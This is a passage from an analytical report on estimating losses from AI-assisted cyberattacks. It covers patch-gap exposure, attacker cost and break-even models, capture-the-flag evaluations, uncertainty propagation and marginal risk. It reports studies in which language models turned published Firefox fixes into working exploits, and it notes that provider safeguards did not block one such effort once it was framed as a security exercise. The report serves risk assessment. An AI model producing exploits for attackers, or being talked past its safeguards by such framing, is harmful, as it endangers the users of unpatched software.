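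The mean also combines two kinds of attack that AI affects differently. Attackers exploited 26 of Qualys' 52 flaws before disclosure and three on the day of disclosure. A model that turns published fixes into exploits can't make those attacks happen sooner, although a model that finds unknown flaws could add more of them. The first kind of model could shorten the delay only for the other 23 flaws. Qualys cautions that the 52 may lean towards high-profile flaws, so 23 out of 52 is a rough estimate of the share exploited after a delay. Every such dataset also omits flaws that attackers haven't exploited yet, some of which will later have long delays, so delays in recent years look shorter than they will once the data are complete.

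An analyst should therefore calculate the exposure for each flaw, or for groups of flaws with similar timing, and average the results. If a flaw is exploited before its fix exists, S(t) is 100% until the fix arrives. With steady patching and a 43-day median, an exploit that appears seven days before the fix creates 11% more exposure than one that appears on the day of the fix, and an exploit that appears 182 days before it creates nearly four times as much. However, attackers often use such early exploits on a few chosen targets, so system-days before the flaw becomes public may carry a much lower risk of attack than those after.

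### Exploits that arrive before the update

Open-source projects often publish a fix in their source code before they ship it to users. During this patch gap, attackers can study the fix while every user still has the flaw. Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 published fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in under an hour. The median gap between publishing these fixes and releasing them was 19 days.

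Mythos Preview was not generally available, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can now do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet shipped, and it then worked without help. Its goal was to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

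GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

Six versions in 40 days means each was current for just under a week. An exploit ready after two days would work against every user for nearly five days. If half of the remaining users then install the fix every three days, the average user stays vulnerable for only 4.3 days after the release, so the patch gap roughly doubles the exposure. With the 19-day gap from the spring, exposure would be about five times as high as for an exploit that appeared on release day. For servers with a median patch time of 43 days, the same 19-day gap would add only 27%. Shipping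 fixes sooner therefore cuts exposure by a larger proportion where users already update quickly.

Firefox has about 200 million users, but an attacker reaches only those who open the malicious page. If the page gets 10,000 Firefox visits a day, five days of full exposure put at most 50,000 visitors at risk. For browser attacks, the number of visitors an attacker can attract takes the place of the scan count used for servers.

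Six successes out of six are also weaker evidence about future versions than they seem. The attacks on the most recent versions needed an additional, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so an attacker would now need to find another. Similar attempts against Chrome failed despite using about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

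On the other hand, an attacker doesn't need to exploit every fix. Mythos Preview's success rate of eight out of 18 is 44% per fix. If a release contained five similar fixes and the results were independent, the chance of exploiting at least one would be 95%. (Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine on its own, so attacking the whole browser would take further steps.)

Attackers may not have to wait for a published fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, from only a rough idea of the flaw. If that becomes common, an estimate that counts exposure only from the fix's release will miss part of it.

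The $1,000 per version covers only the successful attacks once the test setup was ready. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 per version. An attacker could skip some of that work, and one who attacked every new release could spread the cost of the rest over many more versions.

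## Modelling attackers' costs and how often they attack

An unpatched system leads to a loss only if somebody attacks it. The number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes depend on what an attack costs and earns, so analysts can start from prices to estimate both numbers.

### The cost of one success

If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, so

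cost per success = c / p

At $50 a try and a 5% success rate, one success costs $1,000 on average. But an attacker who gives up after spending $1,000 has a 36% chance of having no successes, and one who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs to budget for 59 tries, or $2,950.

The formula also assumes that the attacker moves on after a failure. Suppose tries succeed 9% of the time against half of all targets and 1% of the time against the other half, which averages 5%. An attacker who picks a new target at random for each try still pays an average of $1,000 per success. An attacker who keeps trying one particular target until an attack succeeds pays an average of $556 for an easy target and $5,000 for a hard one, or $2,778 overall. With the same model, a criminal looking for any victim therefore pays less per success, on average, than a spy who wants a specific one.

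Somebody also has to find out which tries worked. If r is the share of tries that need checking and v is the cost of a check, then

cost per success = (c + r × v) / p

If a person checks every try, and each check takes $200 worth of their time, the cost per success rises from $1,000 to $5,000. If the model reports all its successes and wrongly reports 10% of its failures as successes, the person has to check only the 14.5% of tries reported as successes, and the cost per success is $1,580. Hacking often needs no human check, because a program can test whether a command ran on the target or whether the money arrived.

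### When 5% is worse than 50%, and when it isn't

When a defender notices a failed attempt, the attacker can lose more than the cost of the attempt. They may have to replace servers, or may lose an exploit that was valuable only while it was secret. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs an extra D, the cost per success is (c + (1 − p) × D) / p, excluding the cost of checking. The table compares two invented models.

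| | Cheap, unreliable model | Expensive, reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per try | $50 | $2,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 50% |
| Cost per success if failures cost nothing extra | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost per success if each failure costs another $1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

If nobody notices the failures, an attacker with $100,000 gets 100 successes from the unreliable model and 25 from the reliable one. The reliable model yields more successes once a failure costs more than about $167. A ranking by success rate would put the reliable model first in both cases.

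Attackers can write and test exploits on their own copy of the software, where nobody sees them fail, but their failures can be detected when they move through a victim's network. A 5% success rate is therefore more worrying on an exploit-writing benchmark than on a test of lateral movement.

### The break-even condition

An attempt makes money on average if

p × R × (1 − k) > c + L + a × F

Here R is the revenue from a successful attack, k the share that launderers and other middlemen take, c the cost of computing and tools, and L the cost of labour. The last term represents the risk of arrest, where a is the chance that an attempt leads to arrest and F is what the attacker would pay to avoid it. Economists have modelled crime in roughly this way since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

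A hypothetical ransomware gang succeeds in 2% of attempts, collects an average of $100,000 per success (counting victims who refuse to pay as zero) and pays 30% of that to middlemen. Its expected revenue is $1,400 per attempt. If each attempt takes $200 of tools and $1,200 of labour, and carries a risk of arrest equivalent to $300, the gang loses an average of $300 per attempt and has no reason to attack. If a model costing $50 per attempt reduces the labour to $300, the gang makes an average of $550 per attempt, even though its success rate is still 2%.

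The inputs vary between attackers. Someone in a country that doesn't extradite hackers may put F close to zero, and L should reflect what a person could earn from other work. The same model can therefore make an attack worthwhile in one place and not in another.

The live smart-contract scan by Xiao and colleagues only just broke even. If its running costs fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, the profit per find would rise from $109 to about $1,700.

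### Why attack numbers can jump

Suppose an intruder could get $1 million from each of a country's 100 large firms, $50,000 from each of its 10,000 medium firms, and $2,000 from each of its million small firms. Each attempt costs $200. A firm is worth attacking if it would yield more than the average cost per successful attempt.

| Success rate | Cost per success | Firms worth attacking | Successes from one try at each |
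|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | $40,000 | 10,100 | 51 |
| 2% | $10,000 | 10,100 | 202 |
| 9% | $2,222 | 10,100 | 909 |
| 11% | $1,818 | 1,010,100 | 111,111 |

The number of attempts doesn't change as the success rate rises from 2% to 9%, but it grows a hundredfold between 9% and 11%. The same increase can happen with the success rate fixed at 9% if the cost of an attempt falls from $200 to $170, because every small firm then becomes worth attacking.

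Real firms vary more smoothly in value, so the number worth attacking changes gradually rather than in steps. If the number of targets worth more than x is proportional to x^(−α), the number worth attacking is proportional to (p/c)^α, where p is the success rate and c is the cost of an attempt. The number of successful attacks is then proportional to p × (p/c)^α. With α = 1, doubling the success rate quadruples the number of successful attacks, whereas a risk model that holds the number of attempts fixed would predict only a doubling.

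The number of attacks will usually lag behind the number that would be profitable. Criminals have to hear about a method, learn it and find partners, and several gangs may go after the same victims. Victims also respond by patching or refusing to pay. The break-even model is better at showing where a surge in attacks could come from than at predicting when it will happen.

### Google DeepMind's framework

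In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that treats AI's main cyber risk as a fall in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of household goods.

Google's threat analysts had catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, such as researching known flaws, improving scam emails and adding encryption to malware. From these and other incident records, Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a site with traffic), intercepting communications, SQL injection, zero-day attacks, and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page). They favoured types that are common, severe and likely to benefit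 from AI. The last criterion is useful for finding dangers, but it probably means that the cost of the chosen attacks falls faster than the cost of attacks in general.

Next, Rodriguez and colleagues used incident records and a survey of ten Google offensive security specialists to identify the expensive steps. The specialists considered thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, they estimated the working days and money that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

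| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the exploit or malware) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (theft, spying or damage) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
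| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 average is mostly due to SolarWinds. Without that attack, the average for the phase is $16,500. Staff at one company estimated these figures, with at most two people assessing each attack, so they are more useful for ranking the phases than for budgeting an operation.

The third step was to find tests for the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Finally, they ran a model on the challenges, aiming to estimate cost savings for each phase from its results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was allowed 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small syntax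 errors or kept retrying generic approaches. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and at larger scale, not giving them breakthrough abilities.

The last conversion is the weak point. A solved challenge shows that a model can do one task in an attack phase, but not what fraction of the phase's labour it would replace, and the price index can't be calculated without that fraction. The potential savings appear as a heat map of attack types and phases, not as a price.

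According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, which is partly why Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for serious cyber risk. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, showing that the difficulty of combining the steps of an attack no longer reliably stops the leading models, at least on networks without active defenders.

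Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. This is a poor measure of cost, because a challenge solved once in 200 attempts costs 200 times as much per success as one solved every time. But even 200 attempts at a hypothetical $50 each come to $10,000, or about a week of the specialists' time at $500,000 a year. Publishing the number of attempts per success would make the scores much more useful for the cost estimates they are meant to inform.

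Evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weakest area in Irregular's tests, although *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) had argued that AI could be particularly effective at evasion and at keeping long-term access, two areas that most tests neglected. Irregular's evasion challenges may have been harder than its others, but evasion doesn't look like the first step that AI has made cheap for attackers.

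### AI, labour and exploits on the open market

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of zero-day exploits, Ablon and Bogart found that turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. If labour costs $500,000 a year, that is about $30,000. Epoch AI's successful Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each in computing. The tasks aren't identical, and the $1,000 leaves out preparation, but the gap is large enough that some correction for these differences wouldn't close it.

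An attacker can also buy an exploit. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised $5–7 million for a zero-day attack on iPhones and up to $3 million for one on Chrome. These prices are far above the cost of writing the code, because the seller first has to find a suitable flaw and the buyer is also paying for secrecy. They indicate roughly what an attacker who can't build an exploit would have to pay. The model should take the cheaper of building and buying, then divide that cost by the number of victims the exploit reaches before it stops working. A $3 million exploit used on ten people costs $300,000 per victim, while a $1,000 exploit that works on 10,000 visitors to a web page costs ten cents per victim.

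Cheap bug-finding could raise or lower the market price of exploits. More people would have exploits to sell, but software makers would also find and fix more flaws, which would make the remaining ones rarer.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest when models first reach the score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If an attack is unprofitable only because computing costs 100 times too much, a steady 13-fold yearly fall would make it profitable in about 22 months, and a 4.7-fold fall in about three years.

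Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games, not hacking. Other estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work on cost-of-pass (another name for cost per success) that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Programming is closer to hacking, but the data are thin. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a forum analysis, gives halving times between 1.03 and 2.43 months for one coding test, depending on the statistical method. These imply a yearly fall of between 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold. A forecast for attack costs should include slow and fast cases instead of relying on the single figure of 13.

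Cheaper AI lowers only the part of the bill that AI accounts for. If AI does a share s of the work and its price falls by a factor of f, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − s + s/f)

If AI did all the weaponization and reconnaissance in Google's survey, which together make up 55% of an attack's cost, it might at first cost as much as the people it replaced. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would then reduce the cost of the whole attack to 49% of the original, and a second 13-fold fall would reduce it only to 45%.

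### Getting paid

The phases in Google's survey end when the attacker has stolen or damaged something. A criminal still has to turn that into money, by negotiating a ransom or selling the data, and then launder the proceeds. Including these steps would increase the part of an attack's cost that cheaper hacking does not reduce.

A percentage fee and a fixed cost have different effects. If launderers take 30% of every ransom, small victims can still be worth attacking. But if each successful break-in also needs H dollars of human work, the attack pays only if

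R × (1 − k) > c/p + H

ignoring the other costs. With free AI the term c/p disappears, but H remains. In the example of the million small firms, each yielding $2,000, an H of $3,000 would keep all of them unprofitable however good the model became, and the hundredfold jump would not happen.

Attackers are limited by capacity as well as cost. A gang whose negotiators can handle 500 victims a year gains little from breaking into 5,000, except the chance to pick the richest 500. Negotiation is probably the easiest of these steps to automate, since it is mostly written messages. Laundering seems harder, because it relies on accounts that banks and exchanges can freeze and on people willing to take part. An analyst who finds that gangs are automating negotiation with language models should lower H and re-estimate how many small targets have become worth attacking.

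### Attackers who aren't in it for the money

Investigators have blamed states for most of the thirteen attacks in Google's survey, and a state intelligence service doesn't need an operation to make a profit. If it has more targets than it can afford to attack, its number of successes is its budget divided by the cost per success, so successes rise gradually as the cost falls, doubling when the cost halves. If it has only a few targets, it may keep attacking the same ones and spend the savings on staying hidden. A shortage of trained staff and the fear of retaliation may limit its attacks more than computing costs do.

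Revenue is also a poor guide to the harm such attackers cause. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, displayed a ransom demand but mainly destroyed data. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. North Korea is a mixed case because its hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the state, so the profit model fits them fairly well if the analyst sets the cost of arrest near zero.

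Skill is usually the main barrier for vandals and people with a grudge. Suppose 10,000 people would like to shut down a hospital's computers and 1% of them know how. A tool that 20% of them could use would raise the number of capable attackers from 100 to 2,000, even if it cost each of them a few hundred dollars and earned them nothing. To estimate that change, an analyst needs studies of how much a model helps novices and a rough estimate of how many people have the motive.

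## A worked estimate from score to expected losses

The estimate of a year's losses is the product of the inputs from all the earlier steps. In the example below, whose inputs are all invented, criminals use one AI model to write exploits for internet-facing software.

| Input | Invented value | Running result | Method, by section heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious new flaws a year | 200 | 200 flaws | "Finding out which population the test tasks represent" |
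| Share the model can exploit (raw score 60%) | 35% after reweighting | 70 exploits | "Reweighting the score by target type and severity" |
| Share of exploits that attackers act on | 20% | 14 campaigns | "Modelling attackers' costs and how often they attack" |
| Reachable systems per flaw | 5,000 | 5,000 systems per campaign | "Counting the systems that can be reached and are unpatched" |
| Share still unpatched | 80% | 4,000 systems | The same section |
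| Share of those attacked | 10% | 400 attacks | "Modelling attackers' costs and how often they attack" |
| Share of attacks completed | 25% | 100 intrusions | "From a solved task to a completed attack" |
| Average loss per intrusion | $150,000 | $15 million per campaign | Records of past losses |

Fourteen campaigns with 100 intrusions each make 1,400 intrusions a year, and the expected loss is $210 million.

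A naive estimate multiplies the raw score by the number of flaws and the number of reachable systems: 60% × 200 × 5,000 = 600,000. At $150,000 each, the total is $90 billion, or 429 times the full estimate. Reweighting the score accounts for a factor of only 1.7 in that gap, patching for 1.25 and failed attacks for 4. The remaining factor of 50 arises because attackers ignore most of the exploits and most of the vulnerable systems.

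### Subtracting what people would do alone

Some of the $210 million would be lost even without AI. Suppose that people working alone write exploits for 10% of the flaws (this figure is also invented) and the other inputs stay the same. That gives 20 exploits, 4 campaigns, 400 intrusions and $60 million in losses. AI therefore adds $150 million.

This subtraction assumes that the model can exploit every flaw that people would have exploited anyway. If the two sets of flaws overlapped only by chance, people and the model together would exploit 41.5% of the flaws, and AI would add $189 million. If they didn't overlap at all, AI would add $210 million. An analyst can check the overlap by running the model on flaws that people have already exploited.

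Losses with AI are 3.5 times losses without it. This ratio depends only on the two exploit rates, because an error in the number of reachable systems or the loss per intrusion changes both totals by the same proportion. This is one reason to trust relative results more than dollar figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same for its own cyber models.

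### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Suppose that five of the inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three: the share of exploits acted on, the number of reachable systems, the share attacked, the share completed and the loss per intrusion. For each input, the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is more than three times the estimate and a 5% chance that it is less than a third of it. This gives a 90% range of $50,000 to $450,000 for the loss per intrusion.

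A common choice for this kind of uncertainty is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Engineers who assess the risk of equipment failures call the 95th percentile divided by the median the error factor, as Britton, Al Hassan and Ring explain in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. When an analyst multiplies independent lognormal inputs, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms. The error factor of the product is therefore

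F = exp( √( (ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + … + (ln Fₙ)² ) )

For five inputs, each with an error factor of 3, the combined error factor is 3^√5, or about 12. The 90% range for total losses is then roughly $18 million to $2.45 billion. Setting all five inputs to their low values, and then all to their high values, would give a far wider range.

Monte Carlo simulation gives the same answer. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, multiplies them, records the total, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the totals form the 90% range. Slob (*Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, 1994) points out that a desk calculator is enough when every input is lognormal and the model only multiplies. Simulation is more useful when the model also adds or subtracts, or when some inputs have limits. For example, a lognormal distribution allows a small chance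 that attackers complete more than 100% of their attacks. Capping the three percentages at 100% lowers the average total by about 3% here, but the error would be larger for percentages closer to the limit. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by using beta distributions, which can't go above 100%.

In a simulation of the losses that AI adds, each draw should use the same number of reachable systems, loss per intrusion and other shared inputs for the cases with and without AI. If the program draws these values separately for each case, about 28% of the draws will show AI reducing losses, purely because the case without AI happened to get higher values.

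### Why the mean is three times the median

The $210 million is the median of this distribution, so the true expected loss is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean is $640 million. It is higher because each input's high values are further from the median than its low ones. For the loss per intrusion, the top of the range is $300,000 above the median and the bottom is only $100,000 below it. An input with an error factor of 3 has a mean 1.25 times its median, and with five such inputs the ratio of mean to median is 1.25⁵, or about 3.05.

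Multiplying the medians of independent lognormal inputs gives the median of their product, and multiplying their means gives the mean. A common error is to multiply five best guesses, which are usually closer to medians than to means, and call the result the expected loss.

The mean is the right figure for comparing the cost of a defence with the losses it would prevent on average, but it depends heavily on unlikely cases. The highest 5% of the draws contribute 44% of the mean, and the true value has only a 23% chance of exceeding it. An analyst should therefore also report the median and the chance of exceeding some important sum. In this example, expected annual losses have about a 15% chance of exceeding $1 billion.

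Even a correct mean can hide an important possibility. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examined estimates of the number of civilisations in our galaxy, which researchers make by multiplying several very uncertain factors. In a simple illustration, the chance of a civilisation arising at each of 100 billion stars was the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives 100 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. When Sandberg and his colleagues simulated the uncertainty, the average was still 100, but the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. They also recombined published guesses for the real factors and got a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100.

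Britton and colleagues warn about a related problem when adding uncertainty to an existing single figure. If the analyst treats the $210 million as a mean instead of a median, the median drops to $69 million and the 90% range becomes $6 million to $800 million. With the mean fixed, widening the uncertainty moves most of the distribution downwards, so knowing less seems to mean less risk. Britton and colleagues recommend keeping the median fixed by default. Murray and colleagues saw a similar effect when their simulated experts gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for the baseline. The mean sometimes fell, although the experts had expected little change.

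All these ranges describe uncertainty about the average year, and actual years would vary more. Even if every input were right and campaigns started independently, the number of campaigns in a year would usually range from 7 to 22. A single unusually destructive campaign could also cause greater losses than the estimate for the whole year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

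### When the errors move together

The factor of 12 depends on the five errors being independent, which they may not be. An analyst who overestimates criminals' skill will probably set both the share of systems attacked and the share of attacks completed too high. The table shows how quickly the range widens as the correlation between the errors (measured on the logarithmic scale) increases.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Error factor | 90% range | Mean |
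|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $18 million to $2.45 billion | $640 million |
| 0.3 | 38 | $5.5 million to $8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1 | 243 | $0.9 million to $51 billion | $55 billion |

In the last row, all five inputs are wrong in the same direction by the same factor, so the error factor is 3⁵ = 243. The mean is above the top of the 90% range, which shows how poorly a mean can summarize a very uncertain quantity. Perfect correlation is unlikely, but a correlation of 0.3 would be easy to overlook and triples the error factor.

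Overconfidence is an even bigger problem. According to Britton and colleagues, experts who are asked for their 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to their 25th and 75th. If that were true of all five inputs in the example, the error factor for the total would be about 400, even if the errors were independent.

Correlation among the flaws is a separate problem because it makes both the central estimate and the range wrong. Suppose half the flaws affect 9,500 reachable systems each and the other half affect 500, so the average is still 5,000. If attackers run all 14 campaigns against the widespread flaws, the expected loss is $399 million, almost twice the original estimate. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) makes this criticism of a similar formula that US agencies used to assess terrorism risk. The remedy is again to model each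 group separately.

### Finding the input that matters most

In a model that only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the result. Changing each input by 10% in turn therefore can't show which one matters most. What differs is how uncertain the inputs are. An input's share of the total uncertainty is

(ln Fᵢ)² / ( (ln F₁)² + … + (ln Fₙ)² )

where Fᵢ is its error factor. The five inputs in the example have equal shares of 20%, and learning one of them exactly would reduce the overall error factor only from 12 to 9. The example has so far treated the reweighted success rate as exact. Giving it an error factor of 1.3, for a range of about 27% to 45%, raises the overall factor from 11.7 to 11.8. Running more benchmark tasks would therefore do almost nothing to narrow the estimate of total losses.

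The success rate matters more for the losses AI adds, because the 10% baseline is subtracted from it first. Over the same range, the added losses rise from about $102 million to $213 million if the other inputs stay at their central values.

The loss per intrusion is probably more uncertain than a factor of three, since published figures count different things:

- In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the median cost that businesses gave for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0.
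- NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers insurance claims, puts average costs for companies with under $2 billion in revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports that the median loss from significant, publicly known incidents rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over about 15 years.

Replacing $150,000 with $3 million would raise the central estimate to $4.2 billion, but that would mean assuming every intrusion is serious enough to become public. The insurance average is a closer match for the invented figure, although many intrusions never lead to a claim. Insurance data also leave out some losses. For instance, the figures in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) cover only insurable losses that insurers have paid or set aside money to pay.

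The loss figure has to be a mean over intrusions, since multiplying a median by the number of intrusions doesn't give total losses. The British median is zero, so using it would give an estimate of zero for any number of intrusions. In NetDiligence's data, 66 of the 8,936 claims from smaller companies reached $5 million, and those 66 add at least $37,000 to the mean claim. The number of attacks per victim is also uneven. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that businesses in the British survey that experienced cybercrime had a median of three crimes and a mean of 19.

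If the loss per intrusion had an error factor of 10, it would account for 52% of the uncertainty and raise the overall error factor to 24. The loss data would then be the best thing to improve first.

But the most uncertain input is worth studying only if the answer could change a decision. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this point about research on attacks in general. With the original five error factors, the estimate of AI's addition ranges from about $13 million to $1.75 billion. A $5 million programme that prevented half of the addition would be worth its cost even at the bottom of that range, so its sponsors could go ahead without further research. A better estimate could change the decision on a $100 million programme.

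### Total and marginal risk

The $210 million is the total, or absolute, risk from these attacks. The $150 million is the uplift in harm, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls marginal risk. A company deciding how much to spend on security needs the total, because its losses are the same whether or not the attacker used AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure, because many of the inputs that are hardest to estimate are the same with and without AI.

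Marginal risk can be misleading when the baseline moves. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each raises the share of flaws that attackers can exploit by five percentage points, so the share grows from 10% to 35%. Each release adds $30 million to annual losses compared with the previous model. If every developer accepts up to $50 million of marginal risk, all five releases are within the limit, but together they add $150 million to annual losses. Williams and colleagues and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both call this unnoticed growth in total risk a "boiling frog" effect.

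If two models can exploit the same 35% of flaws, withdrawing only one would not reduce expected losses, so each has a marginal risk of zero while the other remains available. Withdrawing both would reduce expected losses by $150 million a year.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to stay more protective than the rival. This makes sense if attackers can already get everything they need from the rival's model. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify a rival's capabilities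 and safeguards, and that attackers may be able to do more with two models than with either alone.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use. They can avoid much of the confusion by doing so and by reporting three figures: the total, the increase over a fixed baseline without AI, and the increase relative to models already available.

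### Mistakes to look for

Double counting often happens when an input already includes an earlier step. Suppose the 25% completion rate came from records of all attempted attacks, including those on patched systems. It would then already reflect the failures due to patching, so multiplying it by the 80% unpatched share would make the estimate a fifth too low. Murray and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving out any step that could fail only for a reason an earlier step has covered.

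The same losses can also appear in two models. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into networks and sell the access to ransomware gangs. Murray and colleagues' model of these brokers includes the cost of the ransomware attacks that follow, because most of the harm happens after the sale. Adding its result to that of a ransomware model could count those losses twice.

Mixed units are harder to spot because the arithmetic still works. The example counts intrusions into systems, but most loss figures are per organisation. If the average victim had four compromised systems and lost $150,000 in total, the 1,400 intrusions would affect 350 organisations and cost $52.5 million. Campaigns and attacks are also easy to confuse. One phishing campaign can reach thousands of people, so a success rate per campaign is very different from a success rate per message.

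A baseline drawn from recent incidents may already include attacks that relied on AI. Suppose attackers exploited 15% of flaws last year, and a third of those exploits depended on AI. Using 15% as the human baseline would raise baseline losses from $60 million to $90 million and reduce the added losses attributed to AI to $120 million. Older data avoid this problem but miss changes unrelated to AI, such as slower patching. One solution is to take the human exploit rate from older records and the other inputs from current ones.

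Holding defences fixed can make an estimate too high or too low. If AI leads to more attacks, companies may patch faster or monitor their networks more closely, and losses will be lower than estimated. Murray and colleagues leave these reactions out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. But attackers respond to defences too. Halving the share of unpatched systems, from 80% to 40%, halves the estimate to $105 million. Losses would stay at $210 million, however, if each gang can manage 400 attacks per campaign and picks its targets from the 2,000 systems still unpatched.

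Brown and Cox show that ignoring attackers' choices can lead to the wrong defence. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A defender using a standard analysis expects plan B and spends the whole defence budget on stopping it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, they will switch to plan A 40% of the time, and dividing the budget between the two saves more lives on average. Hackers often have this knowledge because they can test exploits in private.

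## Filling the gaps with expert judgement: nine cyber risk models

Nobody has measured how many criminal gangs a new AI model would attract, or how often its help would get them through a company's network. Analysts fill gaps like these with expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates, with uncertainty ranges, from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. SaferAI, whose researchers proposed the four-factor equation, applied the method to AI-assisted cybercrime, first in a small pilot in March 2025 and then in nine full risk models that December.

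### A pilot with one benchmark and one attack step

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) started with one step of one attack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500 index, installs malware, takes over administrator accounts, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware, assuming that the phishing had already succeeded and that the group had full use of a language model. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% for a group without a language model.

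To describe the model's ability, the organisers chose five Cybench tasks related to malware. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task in the original competition, and these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the group was to succeed if that task was the hardest its model could solve. They wrote down a first estimate alone, discussed everyone's answers for five minutes, and then gave a final estimate. This is a version of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the organisers then average the final estimates, which may still differ.

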